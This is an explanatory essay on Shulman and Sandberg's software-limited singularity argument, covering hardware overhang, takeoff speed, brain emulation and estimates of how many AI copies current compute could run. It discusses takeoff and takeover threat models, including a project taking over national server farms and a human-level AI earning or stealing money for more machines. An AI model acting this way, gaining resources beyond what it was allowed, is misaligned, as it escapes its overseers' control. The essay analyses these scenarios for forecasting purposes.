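# Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited singularity and the hardware overhang

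## The argument that software, not hardware, holds AI back

The software-limited singularity is the idea that computers may become powerful enough to run a human-level AI long before anyone knows how to program one. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) concluded that an AI arriving early would improve gradually, because it would need nearly all the hardware its makers could afford, while an AI arriving late would improve suddenly, because hardware would by then be plentiful.

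Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Anders Sandberg worked at the University of Oxford. They presented the paper in Munich on 6 October 2010, the last day of ECAP10, the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. It appears on pages 463 to 470 of the proceedings. The next day Sandberg explained its reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). This account follows that post and the paper's published abstract.

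In this debate, human-level AI means an AI system that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can, including AI research. Compute means computing power, measured either as the operations per second available or as the total operations used for a task. In a hardware-limited world, the software for human-level AI is ready as soon as the largest affordable computers can run it. In a software-limited world, the hardware becomes affordable before the software is ready. When programmers succeed, there is a hardware overhang, meaning that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists. The "singularity" in Shulman and Sandberg's title means an intelligence explosion, as in the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level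 AI to AI far beyond it, and is called sudden or gradual depending on how long it takes.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg began with a forecast that several well-known writers had made in different forms. This hardware argument holds that cheap computers equal to the brain will bring human-level AI within a few decades. In the abstract's version, processing power beyond the brain's becomes inexpensive within several decades and the software probably follows within two decades after that, so human-level AI probably exists before 2060. In Sandberg's post, the cheap hardware comes by about 2040, the software takes up to 30 years, and the argument also includes an intelligence explosion, by 2070. The two dates differ mostly because the post allows an extra decade for programming, and programming time is the quantity there is least basis for estimating.

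The first step needs an estimate of how much the brain can compute. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his on the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

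The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that a brain-equivalent machine cost ten million dollars at the time and that the price would halve every four years, reaching about ten thousand dollars in 2025. Under exponential growth, disagreements this size change the forecast little. A factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings, and Moravec believed that computers were then doubling in performance every year. A much larger gap would matter more. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reported that most participants at a workshop the year before thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the machines of the day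 fell short by a factor of up to ten billion, which is about 33 doublings. Sandberg accepted the first step as "pretty plausible".

The argument depends mostly on its second step, from cheap hardware to working software. Moravec defended this step with the history of robot vision, where one MIPS was enough to track a white line and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road. He also explained why AI had disappointed for so long. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets and a growing number of research groups kept AI programs on machines of about one MIPS throughout. After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs soon read text, recognised speech and steered cars across the country.

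Vinge and Solomonoff, whom the abstract cites alongside Moravec, were less committed to this step. Vinge based a forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 largely on the hardware trend. But he also expected the programming to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that hardware would be substantially more powerful than the brain before self-aware machines appeared. He was describing a hardware overhang, though not by that name, seventeen years before the Munich talk. Solomonoff called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and thought it could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. Once it existed, he thought, a machine with human-level ability in some fields might follow in a decade or so.

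For the third step, from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion, Solomonoff wrote down a small model. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers, with *c* and *x* both starting at 1:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

In the first equation, spending adds artificial scientists to the community, and in the second, a larger community makes computing costs fall faster. Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Because each change speeds up the other, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about eleven years if each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign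 that the equations stop holding near that point, and concluded only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. Sandberg rated the third step "moderately plausible" for simpler reasons: people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and humans did not evolve to be good at AI research.

### What the critics attacked

Sandberg named Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers as critics of the second step. Lanier, a computer scientist, complained in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that the core techniques of software "simply haven't kept up with hardware". In one of his examples, indexing the files on a laptop had taken about an hour ten years earlier but ran overnight on a far faster machine. It took longer because there was more to index, the work grows faster than the number of files, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Lanier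 also argued that large programs become "brittle" as old code piles up and small incompatibilities multiply. He saw no evidence that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, could overcome such problems without new intellectual achievements.

These observations concern office computers and bear only loosely on programs that learn. In Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008), *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, doubted Kurzweil's hope for whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does. The interview is weak evidence about software. Hofstadter guessed that emulation was "Centuries, at least" away but added that he was no futurologist, and he admitted that he would have been upset to see machines come close to human intelligence within a few decades.

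Chalmers thought the history of AI suggested that software was the biggest bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He therefore considered hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades but gave it better than even odds before 2100. Even Kurzweil remarked that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was "more controversial".

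### The case for a serial bottleneck

Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware makes AI perform better. According to Sandberg, they found that the link was real but weak in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, and had made larger datasets usable. The growth of computing had also drawn more clever people into computer science. But software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps in performance. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as radically.

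Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen in sequence and that extra people cannot speed up. The necessary insights are rare, and researchers must design an experiment, run it and see the result before moving to the next. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year likely cannot beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten years.

Economists can express that last claim by assuming that yearly progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ lies between 0 and 1. Ten thousand people then achieve in one year 10^(λ−1) times what a thousand achieve in ten. The two teams do equally well if λ is 1, but the larger team gets only about a third as far if λ is 0.5, and a tenth as far if λ is 0, in which case the extra people add nothing. Sandberg's example requires only that λ be below 1, which is easy to believe. His broader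 claim, that algorithmic inventions come little faster than they used to, requires a stronger assumption, because even with λ at 0.5 a workforce twenty times larger should work about four and a half times as fast. For his claim to hold, either λ must be close to zero or ideas must have become harder to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes both effects in its model of software progress.

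The billionfold growth in hardware from 1970 to 2010 is weaker evidence than it looks. By Moravec's account, AI programs got almost none of the growth before 1990, so the extra power in the first half of that period went to other users. It is also unclear how much AI should have improved to match the growth. Computer chess ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Ten million is about 23 doublings, so each doubling added at most about 80 rating points. Hardware plainly mattered in chess, but ratings rose by steady increments, so a billionfold increase in hardware at that rate would not look like a billionfold improvement.

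### Measuring the two shares

Benchmarks that run old and new programs on the same problem can separate the gains from hardware from the gains from software. In December 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published a well-known example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a speed-up of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

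This supports half of what Shulman and Sandberg believed, since software contributed more than hardware, as they thought it often does. But software was not stuck, because a 43,000-fold gain in fifteen years is about a doubling every year. The problem was well defined from the start, and the people working on it always knew what a correct answer looked like. Making a known method faster may be quite different from discovering how to do something no program can yet do, and a serial bottleneck could hold back such discoveries even while known methods rapidly get faster.

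Chess is a clearer example of hardware that could have done more with better software. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke reported that the modern chess program Stockfish, running on a 486 desktop processor from 1994, plays at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A desktop computer could have matched Deep Blue three years earlier if anyone had known how to program it. Overall, hippke credited modern chess algorithms with a gain of two orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years.

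But the comparison counts only the computing needed to run the finished program, not the computing programmers used to find and tune their improvements over the following decades. Someone confined to a 1994 machine might not have found those improvements. Chess programs built on neural networks also lose more of their strength on slow hardware than classical ones do, according to hippke. This matters because the field went on to build neural networks.

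### How deep learning changed the question

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, uses large amounts of compute to produce software. Programmers write a fairly short learning procedure, and a long computation over large quantities of data, called training, produces the model. Running the model afterwards is called inference. Moravec described this arrangement in 1998, in which big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, would process the training data, and every robot would get a copy of the result. When software is produced by training, a shortage of hardware can look just like a shortage of good software.

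Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, continues alongside the growth in hardware, but recent research has cast doubt on whether the two are independent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports support for the hypothesis that some algorithmic advances show their full value only at large scale. If so, a good method could have looked mediocre on the computers of 2010, and part of the slow progress that Sandberg attributed to rare insights was due to limited hardware.

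But Epoch AI also gives an example of better methods partly making up for a shortage of hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 under export controls that restricted its access to the best chips. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. Better methods accounted for much of the difference, including a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text and arithmetic at lower precision. However, DeepSeek was short of hardware only compared with its rivals. Its final run would have taken one chip more than 300 years, and that doesn't include the experiments that led up to it.

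Those experiments are where the modern version of the bottleneck lies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' way of treating it, in which research effort and compute jointly determine how fast software improves. With equal weights on the two, the formula is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

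where *P* is the pace of software progress, *L* the research effort, *K* the compute for experiments, and all three equal 1 today. When ρ is negative, each input needs the other, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. At ρ = −0.2 even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers with today's computers would raise the pace only 32-fold, in line with Forethought's figure of about 30. At ρ = −0.5 the ceiling falls to 4, and at ρ = −1 to 2.

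The formula works the same way with the inputs exchanged. If the number of researchers is fixed and compute is unlimited, the pace of progress hits the same ceiling, which is the serial bottleneck of 2010 expressed in different notation. In a software-limited world, research effort is therefore the scarce input for a long time while hardware accumulates. A strongly negative ρ would make such a world more likely, but it would also mean that a field short of compute could not make up for the shortage with more research effort. Epoch AI's researchers, whom Forethought quotes, know of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

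## Why late software would mean a sudden takeoff

Sandberg gave the reasoning behind a sudden late takeoff in a few paragraphs of *Why early singularities are softer*. With its unstated steps filled in, it has five premises:

1. Hardware keeps getting cheaper during the years when the software is missing.
2. The missing software arrives late and in one step, taking AI from well below human level to human level in a short time.
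3. Extra hardware makes a working AI more effective.
4. People can quickly turn existing computers over to running it.
5. Weaker AI systems are not already putting those computers to nearly as good a use.

If all five hold, the amount of intellectual work that AI can do jumps soon after the first program works.

Sandberg stated the premises about cheaper hardware, late software and the value of extra hardware, but assumed the last two without arguing for them. He wrote that an AI's effective intelligence would be proportional to the fast hardware available to it, because its owners could run more copies, run it faster or give it greater intellectual power. Running more copies is the easiest of these. Running it faster requires a program whose work can be split among many processors. Building a larger, more capable AI may take longer, because in deep learning a bigger model usually requires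 a new training run.

Extra copies of an AI researcher would help less than a faster AI, because they would meet the same serial bottlenecks that Sandberg blamed for the delay in software. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers (a λ of 0.5), a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. A single AI running a thousand times faster would finish each step sooner, at least where the step consists of thinking or computing. The bottlenecks that make software late therefore weaken the argument for a sudden takeoff from copies, but leave the argument from speed mostly intact.

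### The size of the surplus

The numbers in this example are invented, not Shulman and Sandberg's. A project has a fixed budget, which in year 0 buys just enough hardware to run one human-level AI at human speed. The amount of hardware it buys doubles every two years. The table shows how many copies the project can run if the software is ready in year 0, and if it takes another twenty years.

| Year | Software ready in year 0 | Software ready in year 20 |
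|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 22 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Twenty years contain ten doublings, so the late project starts with 2^10 copies, or about 1,000. The early project has as many by year 20, but its world has had two decades to get used to them.

More generally, if the software comes *D* years late, hardware doubles every *T* years, and the first program needs *k* times as much computing as an efficient one would, the number of copies at the start is

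$$N = \frac{2^{D/T}}{k}$$

The result is very sensitive to all three. The late project starts with 32 copies if hardware doubles every four years throughout, or if it stops improving after ten years, however much longer the software takes. If the first program is a thousand times less efficient than it could be, the project can run only about one copy, like a hardware-limited project, despite the twenty-year delay. Programmers might then make the program efficient enough to run a thousand copies on the same machines, but the takeoff would be only as fast as that work, which could take weeks or years.

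### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Sandberg concluded from this that optimists about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to "coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

The economist James Miller had described the case of early software in a 2008 guest post, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his example, a group with $300 million rents roughly $3 billion of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours. That is enough to prove that its brain emulation works, though the emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would then expect costs to fall, and Miller thought this expectation would change the world years before the emulations did. He expected those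 years to be turbulent, with governments spending trillions of dollars to win the race.

Miller also assumed that hardware and software can partly replace each other, so that better software needs less hardware and more hardware can make up for worse software. This is a problem for the late-software scenario, because if a crude method works on a large enough computer, somebody will probably use it as soon as such a computer is affordable rather than wait for an elegant one. A large overhang therefore requires a problem that no affordable amount of hardware can solve by brute force.

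A late but smooth takeoff is easier to defend than Sandberg allowed. Human-level AI might need far more computing power than the usual estimates of the brain suggest, or Moore's law might slow down. Either would make AI late even if the software were ready. Software could also arrive late but in many small steps, each putting more of the hardware to use. The dichotomy is therefore about the gap between hardware and software. The date AI arrives indicates the size of that gap only if hardware arrives on schedule and software arrives all at once.

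The early half is also open to doubt. An AI that arrives when hardware is scarce could still improve suddenly if it quickly found ways to do more with the same machines. According to Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue along these lines that fully automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion in software alone. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI's reply that if research needs both labour and compute, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. If Epoch AI is right, an early takeoff would soon slow to the pace of new hardware, much as Sandberg expected.

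### Whole brain emulation as a test case

Whole brain emulation is a good test because its requirements are easy to separate. Somebody has to scan a brain in enough detail, neuroscientists have to turn the scan into a working model, and computers have to be powerful enough to run the model. Whether there is a hardware overhang depends on which of these comes last.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios to make a rough estimate of how often hardware, neuroscience or scanning would be the last to be ready. The scenarios varied in the simulation's level of detail, the path of computing prices, the dates for scanning and neuroscience, and the computing budget, which ranged from a million to a billion dollars. Hardware came last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

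Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run when the first one became possible. If hardware came last, the number was between a thousandth and one, because the project had only just become able to afford its computer. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the number could be far larger. In the densest half of the results it stayed below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. The most extreme cases combined an unexpectedly simple brain with a breakthrough that came long after computers were powerful enough. Sandberg compared these cases to the scenario in the 2010 paper and was unsure how plausible they were.

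There may also be less warning when the obstacle is neuroscience rather than hardware, because the breakthrough may come after a long period in which the field appeared to be getting nowhere. When hardware is the obstacle, researchers can emulate small animals first, and everyone can see that emulating a human would just take bigger computers.

These results support the link between late software and a large hardware surplus, but not the link between a late date and a sudden takeoff. In Sandberg's model, late arrivals were more often gradual, because the scenarios in which hardware came last tended to be later. This was partly because he assumed serious research on scanning would begin within thirty years, and partly because in some scenarios computing power levelled off and only just reached what an emulation needed.

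The percentages are sensitive to the inputs, which Sandberg described as largely his own guesses. With an older set of data on computing costs, the share in which hardware came last fell to 32 percent and the share for neuroscience rose to 51 percent. The largest surpluses also shrank, because computing power levelled off at a lower point. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected that the model made computing power level off, with costs approaching an absolute floor by about 2040. Without a floor, a long delay in neuroscience produces a larger overhang, so a late emulation would bring a more sudden takeoff.

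In 2010 Sandberg hoped that, if accumulated hardware makes late AI dangerous, people could reduce the danger by speeding up scanning and neuroscience so that emulation arrived while hardware was still scarce. He admitted that the neuroscience might stall, which would recreate the problem. Since then AI has advanced faster than emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says its author took up emulation research mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less certain that it would help, given the speed of AI development.

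### Who could use the surplus

Even when hardware is plentiful, somebody owns it, and most of it is already in use. Hanson and Shulman argued about this in November 2008, two years before the Munich talk. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build brain emulations once an attempt with a one percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He expected the first emulations to be expensive, with several orders of magnitude of savings coming easily and further savings being hard to find. Emulations would then spread through the economy, which would settle into a faster rate of growth.

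Shulman replied that the situation changes once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. From then on computing hardware, not skilled people, limits how fast the project can improve its own software. He expressed this with a short equation:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Here *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent improving emulations, *h* is the hardware available to the project, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge accumulates. Shulman held that if a certain amount of hardware gives steady doubling, ten times as much gives an immediate explosion.

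The equation does not quite support that. Multiplying *h* by ten makes everything happen ten times as fast but does not change the shape of the growth curve. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, growth remains exponential, with a tenth of the doubling time. If efficiency rises more slowly, the growth rate still declines. Even so, a large hardware surplus would have a dramatic effect. With 1,024 times the hardware, ten years of emulated research would take less than four days if λ is 1, or nearly four months if λ is 0.5.

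Shulman thought the hardware would be easy to get. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. A private firm could sell music, games and books made by its emulations, or make secret deals with billionaires. On this account, there can be a hardware surplus without a long delay, so an early takeoff could also be sudden. A project that starts on a thousandth of a country's computers can grow a thousandfold by taking over the rest, even if the software was ready as soon as the project could afford to run it.

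Hanson answered that a firm that can make emulations cheaply has no special advantage in research, because each emulation it keeps for itself costs it the rent somebody else would have paid, and rivals with money can invest in research too. Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could raise the capital it needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's main opponent in the debate, thought that the leader would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail" and that its advantage would snowball. Shulman pointed out that a firm would lose control of its technology by selling it, so it had a reason to keep improving the technology in private first.

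Hanson's objection is a good argument against the idea that one project must win everything, but a much weaker one against a sudden takeoff for the world as a whole. If emulations are cheap and hardware is plentiful, competing firms will be at least as eager as a monopolist to run them on all the available hardware.

### From the paper to *Superintelligence*

*The Intelligence Explosion*, by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, used Shulman and Sandberg's paper as part of a broader case for a rapid transition. It cited the paper to argue that AI might run at far more than human speed from the start. It treated copying separately, saying that owners would buy hardware for more copies until another copy earned less than its computing cost. If the AI were useful enough, its owners would therefore outbid the hardware's existing users.

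Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon developed the case in a 2012 chapter, where they called the surplus hardware a "computing overhang". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom included it in a general account of takeoff. In that account, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power, the effort applied to improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of getting results from that effort. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because a project can improve its AI by running it on more existing machines. Bostrom also described a content overhang, meaning that an AI that learned to read at a human level could quickly absorb what people had already written.

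Both overhangs can be used only once. In the illustration, the late project gets its 1,024 copies and then must wait two years for the next doubling, like any other project. In Bostrom's account, a fast takeoff continues only if the AI itself supplies a growing share of the effort. The overhang makes that easier by providing a large artificial workforce at the start.

### Whether weaker AI would have used the hardware already

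Some early readers of *Superintelligence* thought developers would use up the easy gains before AI reached human level. A machine that reads very fast could learn a lot from the internet, but its makers would probably have had it read the internet while making it that intelligent. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers will already be using a great deal of it. The point about reading proved correct for language models, which developers trained on much of the public internet long before the models could do a skilled person's work.

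Computers that run weaker AI are busy, but their owners can replace the weaker program with a better one overnight. The gain depends on how much better the new program is. If the old one did 90 percent as much useful work on each machine, replacing it raises total output by about a ninth, however many copies of the new program there are. If it did one percent as much, output rises a hundredfold. A sudden takeoff therefore depends on a large jump in software quality, which hardware only multiplies.

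Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such a step is unlikely. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expected very powerful AI to be preceded by somewhat weaker AI, because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and many people will be trying. The weaker AI would already be transforming the economy when the stronger AI arrived. He defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff can still be very fast by historical standards, but it leaves little spare hardware for a first useful AI to use.

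Yudkowsky replied that such precursors can exist without being of much use. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became critical, it was almost critical but had produced hardly any power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. If AI has a threshold like this, weaker systems could exist for years without making good use of the available hardware, until a final insight made all of it usable.

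This shows that a threshold is possible, but spare hardware gives no reason to expect one. The possibility that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more machines adds little support, because a well-funded project would already have bought them. The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from human evolution. Salamon and Bostrom noted that fairly small changes in the size and organisation of the brain gave humans much greater abilities than other apes, though they chose not to base their argument on analogies with evolution. Evolution also did not select for scientific ability, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities and can sell the partial ones they find. Physicists could calculate in advance how large the Chicago pile had to be, but nobody has a theory of intelligence that would allow a similar calculation for an AI threshold.

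## How many copies today's computing power could run

In distinguishing software-limited from hardware-limited AI, Shulman and Sandberg treat the hardware needed to create an AI and the hardware needed to run it as one quantity. In deep learning the two differ, because training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A project with barely enough hardware for its training run is hardware-limited, but once training ends, it can use the same machines to run a great many copies. An early, hardware-limited AI could therefore also have a hardware overhang.

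### Copies on the training machines

A rough calculation gives the size of this surplus. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If training uses *D* tokens and lasts *t* seconds, the same machines can afterwards run

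$$N = \frac{3D}{t\,s}$$

copies, each handling *s* tokens per second. The number of parameters cancels out, so a bigger model does not by itself change the answer. With 15 trillion tokens, a run of 100 days and 13 tokens (about ten words) per second, *N* is about 400,000. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, likewise put the number for the leading models of the time at "probably hundreds of thousands" and expected many millions within a few years. The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it, which is usually too generous.

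In 2024 devrandom, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, made a similar estimate from the performance of actual chips. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second in total, and devrandom allowed each copy 40:

$$\frac{24{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{40} = 1{,}200{,}000$$

If the same ratio held for human-level AI, its developer would have about a million AI workers on the day training finished.

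Another contributor, jacob_cannell, objected that memory would limit the number of copies long before arithmetic capacity did. All the copies can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. If a human-level AI has 100 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and each copy's private memory is only 1 percent as large, then each copy needs a terabyte of its own. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a million copies would need on the order of ten million GPUs.

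When devrandom asked whether training would also need proportionally more GPUs, jacob_cannell said no. In training, a transformer (the design behind most language models) processes a long stretch of text all at once, but it must generate text one token at a time. To keep a GPU busy during generation, the operator has to run up to about a thousand copies side by side, each with its own memory.

Memory limits lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot, but do not eliminate the surplus. A model of 100 trillion parameters is about 1,400 times as large as Llama 3 70B. Training it on the same data and in the same time as Llama 3 70B would take some 34 million GPUs, which have enough memory for nearly three million copies. A developer would more likely train for longer on fewer GPUs, which would hold fewer copies. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a new index that rates chips for inference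 by their memory and the connections between them as well as their speed.

A more serious problem is that 40 tokens per second may not be enough to do one person's work. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, write out long chains of steps before they answer, and they often do better with more steps. After these models appeared, devrandom thought the original scenario less likely, because human-level AI might at first be very expensive to run, which "would mean much less overhang". In Forethought's example, an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

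Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, removing a thousandfold inefficiency would take about two years and eight months. The AI workforce would then grow over years rather than overnight, unless the AI systems themselves found the savings sooner.

### What the machines are doing now

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies' total hardware has grown almost as fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

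Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimated how many human workers the inference part of this hardware could match. OpenAI's machines were generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same hardware's speed by an estimate of the brain's, as the old hardware argument did, gives only about 100,000.

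These are workers only for the tasks that AI can already do. Still, the estimate helps show roughly how much a company could gain by redirecting machines. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its compute for inference and the rest for training and experiments. Moving everything to inference would multiply the workforce by about 2.3. OpenAI had around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so taking over every other AI chip in the world would multiply the workforce by another seven to ten. Together, the two steps would increase it roughly 15- to 23-fold.

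That is a big jump, but nothing like the thousandfold surplus in the earlier illustration, let alone the extreme cases in Sandberg's emulation model. Weaker AI already occupies the hardware, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. New chips will raise the ceiling for everybody. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. (An agent is a copy of a model that can use tools and work through a long task.)

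In September 2026 OpenAI's agents used a small part of this capacity to prove that a fluid flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start smooth and develop infinite speeds, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, almost exactly the rate devrandom had assumed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

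The proof used about 35 billion tokens a day, or 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's daily output a year earlier, although a stronger model probably uses more compute per token. The whole effort comes to between 70 and 2,400 years of human work under Epoch AI's two ways of converting tokens into labour.

The episode also supports a premise that Sandberg assumed without argument, that people can quickly reassign existing computers to a promising AI. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August and launched the effort four days later, on 1 September. After the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model while they were working.

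### What extra copies are worth

Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with about 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But the problems are different, and the larger group started with the Euler solution, so the comparison doesn't show what 10,000 agents could do that 1,000 could not. OpenAI tried to benefit from the larger number of agents by having groups pursue different approaches and then passing the most useful ideas between them.

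In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman treated compute as a stand-in for the number of researchers, since twice as many computers can run two copies of an AI on different problems. He thought that using some of the compute to train a larger AI could bring a larger gain than that. His evidence that research on such a scale would be productive came from the chip industry. Over a period in which the computing a dollar buys rose a millionfold, the labour needed to sustain that progress rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing for a little over four doublings of labour. If computers supply the labour, each doubling of computing provides several times the growth in labour needed for the next one.

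Shulman put more weight on software than on chip design, because a better design helps only chips made afterwards, whereas a company can run better software immediately on the GPUs it already has. He imagined tens of millions of GPUs, each doing the work of 40 people, and a research workforce growing from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

But he thought the intelligence explosion would already be far advanced by then. It would begin with weaker AI, at about the point where AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 percent. Developers might run thousands of copies of a weak system to match one worker. Those copies would use much of the surplus computing power before stronger AI arrived, so this view is closer to Christiano's gradual takeoff than to the 2010 paper's scenario.

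Other work gives reasons to expect less from large numbers of copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency lets AI do more work with the same compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of human-only tasks. As long as that share stays large, extra copies mostly add to the work waiting for humans. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 piece for Epoch AI that even after full automation, progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

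### Better software on the same machines

A hardware overhang supplies AI workers only once, when people start using existing computers to run them. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on the same hardware, would keep increasing their number.

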